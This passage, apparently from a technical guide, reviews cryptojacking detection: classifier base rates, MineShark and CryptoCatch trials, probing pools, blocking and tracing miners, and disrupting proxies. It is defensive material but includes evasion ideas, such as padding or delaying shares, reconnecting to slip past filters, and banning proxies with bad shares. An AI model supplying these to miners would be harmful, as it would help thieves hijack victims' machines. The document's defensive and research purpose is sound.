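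They also point to a weakness in how MineShark prepares its matrix. MineShark cuts all four rows to the length of the shortest, as if both sides always sent the same number of packets. When a pool combines its acknowledgements with its confirmations, the miner sends more packets than the pool. The two halves of a column then come from different moments, and the gap between them grows along the matrix.

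Their own detector had a different weakness. It looks at windows of 25 packets and relies heavily on the exact time of each packet. It missed 2.4% of ordinary mining windows but 38% after manipulation. Their version of the manipulation included a dummy acknowledgement every four seconds. At 15 a minute, the dummies probably outnumbered the real packets and made up most of each window. After they removed all packets without content, the miss rate fell to 0.7%. An attacker could respond by putting content in the dummies.

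### Why balanced tests flatter a detector

To test the detectors that learn from examples, Xi and colleagues reduced the harmless traffic in the test data to match the amount of mining traffic. This makes the effect of each disguise easier to see, but it also makes an alarm seem far more likely to be correct than it would be on a real network, where mining is rare.

The share of alarms that are real depends on the recall *r*, the false-positive rate *f* and the fraction *p* of traffic that is mining:

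real alarms / all alarms = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The next table applies this formula to the results for unfamiliar disguises. The first column assumes equal amounts of mining and harmless traffic. The second assumes that one window in 5,000 contains mining, as in the test by Pastor and colleagues.

| Detector | Real alarms if half the traffic is mining | Real alarms if 1 in 5,000 is mining |
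|---|---|---|
| MineShark | 99.7% | 1 in 16 |
| Crypto-Aegis | 99.0% | 1 in 53 |
| MineHunter | 89.5% | 1 in 580 |
| CJ-Sniffer | 86.0% | 1 in 810 |
| IoT-Light | 51.3% | 1 in 4,700 |

On the balanced data, MineShark and Crypto-Aegis look almost equally good. When mining is rare, checking Crypto-Aegis's alarms takes an analyst more than three times as much work per miner found as checking MineShark's, and even MineShark's alarms are mostly false. The university network where its developers later ran MineShark produced about 10,000 windows a second, so a false-positive rate of 0.3% would mean about 30 false alarms a second. Xi and colleagues and Shi and colleagues therefore both actively probe the suspected server after the classifier flags it.

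The formula also assumes that the false-positive rate stays the same on a new network, which may not be true. When Xi and colleagues ran Crypto-Aegis and IoT-Light on a larger sample from the university's internet connection, both flagged more than 30% of the windows, whereas the same versions had flagged 2.5% and 6.8% of harmless traffic in the comparison. Real networks carry many services that send small messages at regular intervals, such as notifications and clock synchronisation, and a test set can easily contain too few of them. A defender should therefore run a new detector on local traffic for a while before trusting its published error rate.

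### What a proxy pool changes, and what an attacker could change

Mining through a proxy pool keeps most of the traffic pattern. The victim still runs an ordinary miner, which needs jobs and confirmations in the usual order, and the proxy has to pass on new work soon after each block. MineHunter's test should still work, because forwarding a job normally takes a small fraction of a second. The proxy sets its own share difficulty, so shares may arrive more or less often than at a public pool. Job identifiers and login names can also differ in length, changing packet sizes by a few bytes. A detector that learned exact sizes or delays from public pools could miss this traffic, while one that looks for repetition should be less affected.

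The proxy's own connection to the outside pool also follows the pattern. If the proxy were inside the network, as in the relay option that Group-IB found, a detector at the network's edge could still recognise the mining.

A thief who runs the proxy also controls both ends of the victim's connection, which matters more than the disguises in the tests. Feng and colleagues argue that miners can't change their traffic much because public pools require the standard format. They concede that a proxy or tunnel could get around this, but had not seen cryptojacking software do so at the time. With their own proxy, thieves can pad every message to the same length, leave out the confirmations or send dummy packets around the clock, while the outside pool still receives normal Stratum. The thieves would also have to modify the mining program, which few seem to have done so far.

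None of these comparisons included an attacker who adapts to a particular detector. Xi and colleagues say that MineShark doesn't guarantee protection against such attacks. They argue that an attacker would first have to build a substitute model that predicts MineShark's decisions, then turn the features that mislead it into traffic that works on a live network. They suggest running several models side by side with different kinds of windows, so that traffic designed to fool one is less likely to fool the others.

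A simpler method may be enough for an attacker. MineShark's code and weights are published, so anyone can test disguises against it in private until one works. An attacker could also delay messages, which for Monero would reduce profits only slightly, as using Tor does, although Wei and colleagues argue that delays would reduce a miner's profits greatly. If the proxy holds back each share by a random time of up to 10 seconds, or five on average, roughly 4% of the shares would arrive too late to count, a loss that a thief who pays nothing for the electricity could easily accept.

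## Confirming an alarm before acting on it

Because mining is rare, nearly all of a classifier's alarms on a large network are false, and blocking every flagged server would cut off many lawful services. Alarms therefore need a second check that doesn't rely on the classifier.

### Why nearly all alarms are false

Xi and colleagues measured 10,000 windows a second on their university network, so MineShark examined about 864 million a day. Its false-positive rate on test data was 0.1%, which would mean about 864,000 false alarms a day at that volume. A miner that fills one window every ten minutes fills 144 a day. If 50 machines on the campus mined around the clock and the classifier caught every window, they would produce 7,200 real alarms a day, about one in 120 of all alarms.

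Recall has little effect on the share of alarms that are real. If the classifier missed a tenth of the mining windows, the share would fall from one in 120 to one in 134. Halving the false-positive rate would roughly double it, to one in 61. For half the alarms to be real, the classifier could flag only about one harmless window in 120,000.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a similar limit for intrusion alarms in general. Its example is a hypothetical small site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each of which leaves ten records. With perfect recall and one false alarm per 100,000 records, about two thirds of the alarms are real. With 70% recall, 58% are still real. But at one false alarm per 1,000 records, only about 2% are real even with perfect recall, and Axelsson expected staff to ignore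 the alarm by then. The same arithmetic applies wherever the event is rare.

The number of alarms also depends on what the defender counts. MineShark treats a connection as suspicious as soon as the classifier flags one of its windows, so long connections have many chances to cause a false alarm. If errors fell at random on 0.1% of windows, a harmless connection of 700 windows would have an even chance of at least one error. Many connections can also go to the same server.

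| Unit | What it covers | Daily number on the campus network |
|---|---|---|
| Window | Fifty packets of one connection | 864 million examined, 864,000 false alarms at 0.1% |
| Connection | All the windows between one machine and one server | Roughly 14,000 to 100,000 flagged |
| Address | All connections to one outside server | About 100 left after filtering |

The range for connections reflects two figures that don't quite agree. Xi and colleagues report roughly 100,000 flagged connections a day, but also say that filtering removes 99.3% and leaves about 100 addresses, which would imply about 14,000 before filtering.

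### Discarding servers with mostly harmless visits

False alarms cluster on certain services whose traffic happens to look like mining. MineShark therefore judges each server by all the flagged connections to it. If only one window of a flagged connection looked like mining, the program counts the connection as a harmless visit. If several did, it counts it as risky. Connections without any flagged window are left out of the calculation:

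harmless visit ratio = harmless visits / (harmless visits + risky visits)

MineShark discards an address if the ratio is above 0.9. For example, if 980 of a news site's 1,000 flagged connections have a single flagged window, its ratio is 0.98 and MineShark discards it. Mining connections on the campus lasted 1.9 hours on average, long enough for about 11 windows at two shares a minute. If the classifier flags most of those windows, the connection is risky, and a pool with only such connections has a ratio of zero.

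The ratio changes as more visits come in, so an address can move from one group to the other. The number of labelled addresses rose quickly at first and levelled off after about five days. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of popular services that keep setting off the classifier. The threshold also fitted their labelled data. Over 98% of harmless addresses had a ratio of exactly 1, while 98% of risky ones had a ratio below 0.9. If the filter supplied some of those labels, this check is partly circular.

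A miner could evade the filter by reconnecting often. At two shares a minute, a 15-minute connection fills only one window, so it can never count as risky, and a pool with only such connections would look harmless. MineShark actively probes addresses to catch pools that the filter would wrongly discard, but it probes only about 100 a day and presumably can't cover all such pools.

Part of the 99.3% reduction also comes from counting connections before filtering and addresses afterwards. If 14,000 flagged connections led to 2,000 servers, grouping them by server would cut the count by 86% before the filter discarded anything. Grouping still saves work, because an analyst needs to investigate each server only once.

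### Ranking the remaining addresses

About 100 addresses a day is still a lot to investigate by hand, so MineShark ranks them by three measurements:

| Measurement | Suspicious connections or harmless addresses | Mining |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 74% of suspicious connections last under 10 minutes | 1.9 hours on average |
| Average classifier score | Below zero for 62% of suspicious connections | 13.8 on average |
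| Internal addresses contacting the server within two hours | As few as for mining at under 20% of harmless addresses | 1.9 on average |

Addresses with long connections, high average scores and few visitors rank first, followed by those that stand out on two of these measurements, then those that stand out on one. No single measurement is enough. Many lawful programs, for example, keep connections open for hours. Averaging the score helps especially with long connections, because a few flagged windows among thousands of ordinary ones barely raise the average.

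For each address, MineShark adds up the average scores of the risky connections and adjusts the sum by the harmless visit ratio. Xi and colleagues intend the adjustment to lower the sum for addresses with many harmless visits, but the published formula raises it. It multiplies a positive sum by one plus the ratio, so a sum of 20 with a ratio of 0.8 becomes 36. They probably meant to multiply by one minus the ratio, which would give 4.

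The third measurement suits a campus where only a few people or infected machines use each pool. It could mislead the defender in a large outbreak, because 50 infected machines connecting to one proxy pool would make the server look like a popular website. Long connections and high scores would still put the server in the second group. The count may also be too low, because MineShark monitored the traffic after address translation, when several machines can share one address.

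On the day of discovery, the ranking placed 43 addresses used for encrypted mining in the top 4% of the list. A high ranking matters most for this kind of mining because the defender can't search the traffic for Stratum text.

### Checking other ports, related domains and plain text

Pools often open several ports, such as one for plain connections and another for TLS. If a defender finds plain Stratum on one port, an encrypted connection to another port on the same server becomes much more suspicious. MineShark records which ports internal machines contact on a suspicious server and probes those ports. Of the mining addresses it found, 30.8% had more than one service port, and one had 13.

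Domain names can connect different servers in the same way. MineShark looks up the current and past names of a suspicious address, finds other addresses under the same domain, and probes them too. Five groups of related domains contained 41% of the mining addresses. Adding the pools found through these links made the denylist about 69% larger than the list of mining addresses that campus machines had contacted. Domain records cost money and monitoring more addresses slows the program, so MineShark ranks the addresses first.

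In one case, the classifier flagged a connection to a server using unencrypted Stratum. The server's domain had two other subdomains, and probes on the same port confirmed two more pools behind them. Two days later, the classifier flagged encrypted connections to a fourth server, which did not answer the first probe. Because this server ranked high, the program checked its domain and found that it was the first server's domain, which was already on the denylist. The program then probed the fourth server on ports seen on the first and got a mining reply. The first probe of that server had gone unanswered because of a TLS configuration error, which the team corrected.

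If a connection is unencrypted, searching its packets for Stratum's words can confirm or dismiss an alarm much sooner. MineShark does this as soon as the classifier flags a connection, and examines at most 20 packets. At around ten packets a minute, that covers about two minutes of mining, which is usually long enough for a share or a new job to be sent. Searching all the campus traffic would be too slow, so the classifier mainly serves to choose which packets to search.

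### Sending the server a login

Active probing means contacting a suspected server and checking whether it answers as a pool would. The defender sends the first message a miner would send, in each common dialect, with and without TLS. The table combines the templates from Zhang et al. and Shi et al. Its last row is for web page scripts that mine while a visitor has the page open.

| Dialect | Probe | Reply if the login works | Typical error |
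|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | `mining.subscribe` | A result that includes `mining.set_difficulty` and `mining.notify` | Code 20, "Not supported" |
| Monero | `login`, with a wallet address and the password x | The first job and the status "OK" | Code −1, "Invalid address" |
| Ethereum-style | `eth_submitLogin`, with a wallet address | `"result": true` | Code −1, "Invalid login" |
| Monero in a web page | A `start` message with a website's token | `"subscribed": 0` | `noRights` |

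The defender doesn't need an account, because an error can identify a pool just as well as a successful login can. If the defender sends a Monero login to a pool for Ergo, another currency, the pool rejects the wallet with "Invalid address". Some Monero pools tell the miner to update XMRig to a version that supports the current algorithm, which no ordinary web server would do.

Zhang and colleagues used this in two passes to search for unadvertised pools. They first kept the servers whose replies had all the fields of a successful login. Then they collected the error codes and messages that these confirmed pools returned to other probes, and added any server that returned the same error. The second pass could therefore recognise a pool that rejected every login.

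Matching only field names is riskier. Shi and colleagues look for `id`, `result` and `error`, but these fields belong to JSON-RPC, which many unrelated services use. Zhang and colleagues' examples include a server for the Electrum wallet that answers a Bitcoin probe with an "unknown method" error. Its reply has the same fields as a Monero pool's "Invalid address" reply (`jsonrpc`, `error` and `id`) and differs only in the text of the error. Neither reply has `result`, so a rule that requires all three of the fields Shi and colleagues look for would reject both servers, while a rule that requires any one of them would accept both.

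Echo servers can also produce false leads because they return whatever they receive. Their reply to a Bitcoin probe contains `mining.subscribe` because the probe did, so a defender who searched for that word would mistake them for pools.

A mining reply is strong evidence that the server handles mining, but it does not prove that a particular machine was mining there, because the same server may also host the pool's website. To confirm the alarm, the defender still needs to see either a long connection with the typical mining pattern or unencrypted Stratum messages from the machine.

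### Why a pool may not answer

Shi and colleagues tested their probes on 149 pool addresses, and 147 replied. This result offers only limited reassurance, because 124 of the addresses belonged to large public pools, which are open to new miners. The team had set up most of the others itself, using proxy and private pool software from public code repositories with the default settings. Only three addresses, all for mining in web pages, came from hidden pools run by other people. Two of those three did not reply, apparently because they ignored any login without a registered token.

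The test also included only pool servers, so it can't show how often the probe mistakes other servers for pools. It is also dated, as its list of public pools is from November 2023. *A Two-Stage Encrypted Cryptomining Traffic Detection Mechanism in Campus Network*, an earlier poster by Shi, Sun and colleagues, had already reported the same 147 replies.

A probe can miss a real pool if the defender chooses the wrong port or dialect, or uses TLS settings that the server rejects. Some pool software can block listed addresses or cap the number of connections, and a thief who knows how many victims to expect could set the cap low enough to shut out a probe. In the software that Shi and colleagues installed, the list was empty by default and the cap was high. A thief could also accept connections only from known victims, or require a secret word in the login.

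A probe may also get no answer because it stops waiting too soon. Shi and colleagues report that pools usually answer within 75 to 120 milliseconds, and that their program gives up after at most 255 milliseconds. If this limit covers the whole exchange, the program could miss replies from distant servers. The exchange takes three round trips, one each for TCP, TLS 1.3 and the login, which add up to 300 milliseconds if each round trip takes 100.

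A server's failure to answer the probe is therefore weak evidence that it is harmless. MineShark keeps the server's address on its ranked list for further monitoring or a manual check. A defender could also repeat the probe with the port and TLS settings copied from the suspicious connection, which would avoid at least some of these mistakes.

### Privacy and the limits of probing

Probing means contacting strangers' computers, many of which have nothing to do with mining. Xi and colleagues probed each suspicious address once and repeated the probe daily only for confirmed pools. Their probes came from a separate machine with a web page giving their contact details. Zhang and colleagues, whose scans covered far more addresses, sent each port only one probe at a time and explained their purpose in the probe itself. Neither team received complaints.

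Xi and colleagues also had approval from the university's IT centre and its research ethics board, but that does not settle whether trying to log in to someone else's server is lawful in every country where a suspected pool might be. A company would need to check this before automating the probes, particularly if it plans to try many ports. A thief who reads the server's log may also notice the attempt and move the pool.

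On the defender's own network, the more sensitive question is how much of people's traffic the system reads and keeps. MineShark's classifier uses only packet sizes and times. When a search for Stratum keywords finds a match, the system stores 100 raw packets because the security team has to confirm the result by hand. The team sees no content from other connections. MineShark also keeps packet sizes and times from a few connections to retrain the classifier, and deletes them after six weeks.

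### Ten months at a university gateway

MineShark ran from 1 March to 31 December 2023 on a 10-gigabit connection averaging about 7 gigabits a second. It needed five processor cores and one ordinary graphics card, and examined 99.8% of the traffic. The university's commercial detection systems ran alongside it and shared a denylist. MineShark could not add addresses to that list, so its developers could measure how long the other systems took to block a pool after MineShark found it.

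| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Pool addresses that MineShark found before the other systems | 105 |
| Share of recorded mining connections that were encrypted | 17.6% |
| Average lead for plain mining | 5 days |
| Average lead for encrypted mining | 19 days |
| Addresses the other systems never caught | 13 |

The 13 uncaught addresses stayed active for up to 98 days, with a median of 26, and most of their connections were encrypted. VirusTotal did little better than the commercial systems, having linked only 28.4% of the 105 addresses to mining before MineShark detected them. It linked another 33.3% later, and still had not linked the remaining 38.3% when Xi and colleagues submitted the paper.

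The longer lead for encrypted mining is plausible, because the other systems had little readable evidence. Of the pools with encrypted connections, 69.2% used TLS 1.3, which hides the server's certificate. Half of those using TLS 1.2 had no recognisable mining word among the names in the certificate.

MineShark was ahead on all 105 addresses partly because of how the trial worked. If a commercial system blocked a pool first, MineShark had no mining connection to examine, so the pool could not be counted. The number of pools excluded this way is unknown. The trial therefore shows that MineShark caught pools the commercial systems had missed or were slow to block, but not that it would find more pools if it replaced them.

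The trial can't show how many miners every system missed, because nobody had a complete list of the mining on campus. MineShark may have missed some slow miners because it drops an ordinary connection from memory after 60 seconds without a packet, so a machine that often stays silent for longer might never fill a window. The lead times also include any delay between another system's detection and the block.

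Laboratory error rates are a poor guide to how a classifier will perform on a live network. A new classifier introduced on 13 July had a false-positive rate of 0.1% on test data, but the share of live traffic flagged rose from 0.2% to 2.2%. Nearly all the alarms were false, so the real false-positive rate was probably about 20 times the tested one. The number of mining addresses found also tripled. The team kept the classifier because one processor core could sort through more than 500,000 false alarms a day. When confirmation takes so little computation, a defender can use a more sensitive classifier than would be practical if people had to check every alarm.

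### CryptoCatch's results on balanced and campus data

CryptoCatch, which Shi and colleagues published in February 2026, uses a simpler version of the same procedure. Its first stage divides encrypted connections into segments of ten packets and classifies them with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. The second stage probes the flagged servers without filtering or ranking them first, and adds confirmed pools to a denylist.

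The headline F1 score of 0.99 applies to the classifier alone. The dataset contained 766,001 mining packets and a similar number of harmless ones, so mining was about half the traffic. More than a third of the mining packets came from one five-hour Bitcoin recording, although hijacked machines usually mine Monero. If the team split the segments at random, pieces of the same connection would have ended up in both the training and test data, making the test easier.

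The classifier may also partly have learned to tell two networks apart. The mining traffic came mostly from the team's own network, while the harmless traffic came from CIC-IDS2017, a public collection made some years earlier. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) describes the collection as 40 hours of traffic over five days, produced from profiles of user behaviour, and *Benchmarking the Benchmark* (2021) classes it as synthetic. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) cites documented errors in the collection's flow records and labels, which can change a detector's measured performance considerably. The flow-record errors may matter less here, because Shi and colleagues grouped the packets into connections themselves.

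Their second test is more informative. Over six hours, they captured 28,074 encrypted connections on their campus network, of which 150 were mining. With the more sensitive of two settings, the results were as follows:

| Result | Classifier alone | With probing |
|---|---|---|
| Mining connections found | 132 of 150 | 132 of 150 |
| Harmless connections flagged | 3.85%, or about 1,075 | 0 |
| Share of alarms that were real | 11% | 100% |
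| F1 score | 0.19 | 0.94 |

The last two rows follow from the counts. This test used a reduced version of the classifier, with ten measurements of each segment instead of 231. At the same setting on the balanced data, that version had a recall of 99% and an F1 score of about 0.96. On the campus data, its recall fell to 88%. Its F1 score fell to 0.19, mainly because mining made up only about 0.5% of the connections. Even that share is high for a real network. At one mining connection in 5,000, only about one in 220 of the classifier's alarms would be real.

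Probing clearly helped, but the paper's summary of the improvement is misleading. Shi and colleagues write that CryptoCatch cut false positives from an industry average of around 30% to below 5%. They give no source for the 30%, and their own classifier's false-positive rate was already below 5% before any probing. Probing lowered the rate from 3.85% to zero in one test where the team knew the address of every pool. The more sensitive setting found only two more mining connections than the standard one.

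Without filtering, CryptoCatch would have had to probe hundreds of strangers' computers to check the alarms from six hours of fairly light traffic, unless many of the 1,075 harmless connections led to the same servers. MineShark, which does filter, probed about 100 a day on a far busier network.

Neither system can determine whether mining was authorised, even after confirming that a server is a mining pool. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that campus researchers may mine for legitimate experiments. They suggest checking how long the mining lasts and how many devices in the same place use the same pool before deciding what to do.

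## Blocking the pool and finding the mining machine

After confirming that a server is a mining pool, a defender still has to block the traffic and find the machine that is mining. Blocking first can prompt the malware to switch to another pool before anyone has recorded which machine it was on.

### Four places to block

| Where to block | What it stops | Harmless traffic it may break | What a miner with fallbacks does |
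|---|---|---|---|
| DNS lookup | New connections that depend on a listed name | The pool's website, or unrelated sites if the rule is broad | Tries another name or a numerical address |
| Address and port | Connections to a listed server, whatever name led there | Other services at that address | Tries another address or port |
| Recognised session | Mining through unlisted servers too, if the detector recognises it | Anything the detector mistakes for mining | Reconnects, perhaps over TLS |
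| Everything except an allowlist | Every pool that is not on the list | Any lawful service missing from the list | Fails everywhere, unless a permitted machine relays its traffic |

A DNS resolver can refuse a lookup by answering that the name does not exist, or redirect it to a sinkhole that the defender runs. Refusing is simpler, but a sinkhole also records which machines then try to connect and whether they send a mining login. Checking for a login separates infected machines from those where someone only opened the pool's website. Neither method affects a connection that is already open, because the miner has already done its lookup, so the defender has to end that session separately.

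Blocking a pool's whole domain is more reliable than blocking individual server names. Nextron Systems' *Monero Mining Pool FQDNs* (2021) lists six regional server names for one pool, MineXMR, and a miner configured with all six could keep working if only five were blocked. The same page suggests patterns such as `pool.*` and `*pool.com` as a very generic approach. These may help in searching a log, but they are too broad for blocking because `pool.*` also matches `pool.ntp.org`, which many computers use to set their clocks, and `*pool.com` matches `liverpool.com`.

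Blocking a pool's IP addresses also stops miners that connect without looking up its domain name. Darktrace's *From Dormant to Dangerous* describes a miner spread by the malware P2Pinfect. Its configuration pointed to the pool SupportXMR, but it instead tried several IP addresses that appeared to belong to C3pool, all on port 19999, and started mining only when one responded. Refusing lookups of SupportXMR's domain name would not have stopped this miner, and if only one of the addresses had been blocked, it would have tried the next.

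A block that covers every port poses the greatest risk to other services. While mapping the Monero network, Dahan found a server that also hosted a mirror of PyPI, the public library of installable Python software. Blocking only the mining port would keep such a mirror reachable, but the miner might then connect through another port. Many firewalls also apply a new rule only to new connections, so the defender may have to close existing ones by hand.

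Equipment can cut a recognised session only if it sits in the path of the traffic. MineShark received only a copy of the traffic, so it could report pools but not drop their packets. Cutting sessions based only on a classifier's output would also be reckless, because in CryptoCatch's six-hour campus test it would have broken about 1,075 harmless connections to stop 132 miners.

*CryptoGuard* (2025) instead describes cutting sessions with software on the infected machine. Once the software identifies a mining program, it drops that program's outgoing packets regardless of their destination, so the miner can't evade the block by switching to a fallback pool. However, the defender has to install the software on every machine, and an intruder with full control of a machine could presumably disable it.

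An allowlist is the strongest of the four where it is practical. It is practical for a database server, which may need only its backup system and a source of updates, but not for a university, which could never list every site its students need. The list has to be narrow, because allowing all of a large cloud provider's addresses would also allow any proxy pool that a thief rents there.

### From an alarm to a machine

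Suppose that a sensor at the network's edge confirms mining between an organisation's public address, 203.0.113.7, and a pool. Hundreds of computers share that address. The defender should start by saving the DNS log, flow records, captured packets and address-translation log, because equipment routinely overwrites them. The next step is to follow the connection inward. The entries in this table are invented:

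| Record | Entry | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Edge sensor | 14:02:10, 203.0.113.7 port 40112 to the pool | The connection's public address and port |
| Translation log | 14:02:10, port 40112 belongs to 10.20.4.31 port 51544 | The internal address |
| Address-assignment log | 10.20.4.31 lent from 08:55 to 16:55 to the network card ending 7c:19 | The device |
| Inventory | Card 7c:19 is in a software team's build server | The owner |

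Only the port distinguishes the machines behind the shared address. Routers reuse ports, so if two clocks differ by a few minutes, the trace can lead to the wrong computer. Xi and colleagues saw only translated addresses and had no access to the mapping. This protected users' privacy but left the tracing to the university's staff. Without a translation log, the defender can search internal flow records for the pool's address, or redirect the pool's domain name to a sinkhole inside the network, where internal addresses are still visible.

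The same records should then show whether other machines contacted the pool and which other servers the build server contacted. One of those servers may control the malware.

After setting the block, the defender watches what the machine does next:

| Behaviour after the block | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Repeated failed connections to the same server | The block works and the miner is still running |
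| Failures, then a long connection to an unfamiliar server | The miner has a working fallback |
| Silence, with no failed attempts | The thief abandoned the pool, or the machine is off |
| Successful sessions continue | The rule misses an open session, another port or IPv6 |

Xi and colleagues used this distinction in their campus trial. If a pool's last traffic was a long run of failed connection attempts, they concluded that another security system had blocked the pool. If the connections stopped without failures, they concluded that the attackers had probably moved on.

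Watching a miner's traffic can reveal fallback pools that no list contains, but it leaves an intruder's program connected. On the campus, an infected infrastructure device had to be blocked immediately, while the response to mining by an ordinary user depended on the organisation's rules. A server with customer data should not stay online just to reveal the miner's fallback addresses.

The defender isolates the machine by cutting all its connections except one for the investigators. Datadog advises preserving the isolated system for analysis, which is a reason not to switch it off or wipe it immediately, since some evidence may exist only in memory.

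The last task is to find out how the intruder got in. Traffic from the hours before the first pool connection is a good place to look, because the machine usually had to download the miner. In one campaign that Dahan analysed, victims had installed pirated software from crackingcity.com, so a lookup of that name shortly before the mining began would explain the infection. A mining botnet that Akamai investigated exploited known flaws in server programs such as Elasticsearch. Removing the miner from such a server without fixing the flaw would leave the server open to the next attacker, and any other server with the same flaw also needs checking.

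### Why a blocked miner still means a compromised machine

Blocking the pool stops a thief from earning mining income on a machine, but the thief still has access to it and could turn to something worse, such as ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. P2Pinfect delivered both a miner and ransomware.

The miner itself often comes back as well. Of the 123 samples tested in *CryptoGuard*, 40 used cron, the Linux job scheduler, to restore themselves periodically. In the published examples, cron started the miner every minute. Other malware adds itself to the commands that run when the machine starts. Stopping the miner therefore achieves little until someone removes these entries, which a network sensor can't detect.

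A miner can keep using the processor even when it earns nothing. In *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (2019), Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil followed Monero campaigns through three changes to the coin's hash function, in April 2018, October 2018 and March 2019. Only 3.5% of the campaigns they had found were still active after the third change. Many of the others had not updated their miners, which kept computing hashes that no pool would accept. A drop in a campaign's income is therefore poor evidence that the infected machines have been cleaned.

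### Nine expired pool domains

To find out how long miners keep trying to connect to a pool that no longer exists, Zhang and colleagues registered nine expired domains that had belonged to malicious campaigns' pools. They pointed the domains at a decoy server and recorded mining logins from 1 to 31 December 2022. The decoy gave out no work and replied only that someone had taken over the domain.

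Six of the nine domains received logins from 1,796 victims in 44 countries. About 69% of the victims were in China. The last column below assumes that each victim kept connecting all month, so the real gaps between connections were probably shorter while a machine was running.

| Domain | Victims | Requests | Average gap per victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most victims | 1,057 | 532,898 | 89 minutes |
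| Most requests | 609 | 11,851,143 | 2.3 minutes |
| Third largest | 116 | 408,482 | 13 minutes |
| Three small ones together | 14 | 10,680 | 59 minutes |
| Remaining three | 0 | 0 | – |

Redirection therefore works on miners that depend on a domain name, and it reveals them even after their operators have apparently lost interest. If the team counted victims by public IP address, though, an office with many infected machines could count as one victim, and a home computer whose address changed could be counted twice. The decoy also could not show whether a machine was mining elsewhere between connections to it.

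Anyone else could have bought the same domains. To find out what would have happened then, the researchers ran four malware samples in a closed environment with their own proxy pool at the old addresses. Three samples started mining immediately. The fourth needed a configuration file, which the researchers copied from the old pool's server, still running at its IP address. That sample started mining after they changed the pool address in the file to their own. Assuming 1,000 hashes a second per victim, they estimated that a new owner could have earned about 1,270 dollars in the month from the nine domains, which had cost less than five dollars.

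The fourth sample's file also had a field for a backup pool, but that field contained the same address and port as the main pool. Blocking a single address would therefore stop at least some miners that appear to have a fallback.

The infected machines' owners were harder to find than the machines. The team reported the infections to the 78 internet providers that the victims' addresses belonged to. By publication, the provider that had supplied the study's flow data had confirmed the malware activity and taken down the domains involved. The team separately reported the pools' servers to 24 providers and hosting companies, two of which acknowledged the reports.

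According to Proofpoint's *Smominru Monero mining botnet making millions for operators*, a much larger redirection in 2018 sent the botnet's traffic to a sinkhole, which counted more than 526,000 infected Windows machines, most of them probably servers. The operators responded by registering new domains but seem to have lost control of about a third of the botnet. Threatpost reported that Smominru recovered to two thirds of its earlier hash rate.

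### Asking a pool to ban the thief

Proofpoint also asked MineXMR, the pool that Smominru was using, to ban the botnet's wallet. The pool did so after several days, and the operators then mined to a new wallet at the same pool. A ban has little effect on thieves who can send new settings to the infected machines. If the wallet is built into malware that they can no longer update, a ban may end their income from those machines.

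Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil had similar results when they reported wallets to the largest pools in September 2018. One campaign, Freebuf, had earned more than 163,000 Monero coins. The following month, MineXMR banned two of the campaign's wallets, which miners had connected to from 5,352 and 8,099 IP addresses. The operators moved to another pool and their income fell considerably, but Monero changed its hash function that same month, so the ban may explain only part of the drop. A second campaign also changed pools after a ban, and it continued to receive payments after the hash function changed.

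Some pools refused to ban wallets. MineXMR cooperated, but only banned wallets with many connections, presumably to avoid punishing ordinary members based only on an accusation. This policy favours a thief who uses a proxy pool, because the victims' machines then reach MineXMR through only a few connections.

An organisation with one infected computer should still report the wallet address if it appears in the packet capture. The report might help other victims, but reporting is too slow and uncertain to replace a local block.

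### Disabling a proxy through the pool's own rules

Akamai found a faster way to stop a campaign that uses a proxy. Checking shares puts a heavy load on a pool's server, especially when the shares are invalid, so most pools temporarily ban a miner that submits too many bad ones. The pool treats a proxy as a single miner, so if enough bad shares come through it, the pool bans it and all the victims behind it stop receiving work at once.

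Dahan used this method to cut the proxy mentioned earlier from 3.3 million hashes a second to zero. The campaign's income fell by 76%, from almost 50,000 dollars a year to 12,000. These figures are annualized, since Akamai described the campaign in March 2025 and the disruption in June. The proxy had earned about 26,000 dollars a year, so removing it should have left roughly 24,000. Dahan writes that the disruption threw the campaign out of balance, but does not explain the rest of the loss.

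The method doesn't work when victims' machines connect directly to a public pool, because the pool would ban only the address that sent the bad shares. For those cases, Dahan used another pool rule, which suspends a wallet for an hour if too many miners use it at once. When Akamai tested this on a small campaign at the MoneroOcean pool, running at 22,000 hashes a second, the campaign stopped mining but recovered once the test ended.

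An ordinary company should get legal advice before trying either method. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to impair a computer's operation without authorisation, and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also covers intentional damage to other people's systems. Neither law has a general exemption for private defenders who target criminals. It would be hard to argue that leaving a proxy open gives others permission to shut it down, even if it arguably gives them permission to connect. The proxy may also belong to a lawful miner or run on a hacked server whose owner is another victim. A defender with good evidence can more safely take it to the pool's operator, who can ban the account under the pool's rules, or to the police, who can seek a court order.

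Disabling a proxy also leaves every victim's machine infected. The campaign in Akamai's test had several proxies and an update mechanism that its operators could use to reconnect the machines and restore the botnet.

### Judging whether a block worked

The most useful measure is the time from a machine's first contact with the pool to the end of its last successful session. Suppose stored flow records show first contact on 3 March, the alarm came on 8 March and the defender blocked the pool on 9 March, but an open session lasted until 11 March. The time from alarm to block is one day, but the miner had access to the pool over a span of eight days. The average delays of 5 and 19 days in the MineShark trial are counted from when MineShark first detected a pool, so they exclude any earlier mining.

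A session should count as successful only if the pool sent work or accepted shares. If the traffic is encrypted, the defender can look for the usual exchange of small messages instead. Failed attempts and connections to a sinkhole should not count, because otherwise a working block would look like a failure for as long as the miner kept trying to connect.

The defender should also check whether the machine has contacted another pool. A lack of new alarms is weak evidence that it hasn't, because the miner may have switched to an encrypted connection to an unlisted proxy. It is better to review every new long-lasting connection from the machine for several days, and to check whether other machines have contacted the same servers. If mining resumes after the machine has been cleaned and reconnected, that suggests the intruder left something behind or got in again the same way.

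A public pool's page for the thief's wallet can help to judge whether action against a whole campaign worked, but it is almost useless for checking a local block. One machine computing 1,000 hashes a second would contribute about 0.02% of the 5.6 million hashes a second that Dahan saw on one wallet's page. Even if the wallet's rate falls to zero, the thief may only have changed wallets.

A defender can first set a new rule to log matches without blocking them for a few days, to see how much lawful traffic it would block. If 40 machines match and only two show other signs of mining, the rule is probably too broad. Once the block is active, users will report some mistakes, but automatic updates and backups can fail without anyone noticing. The defender therefore needs to keep reviewing blocked connections, particularly those from machines that show no other sign of mining.

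## What an AI agent on a stolen machine sends and receives

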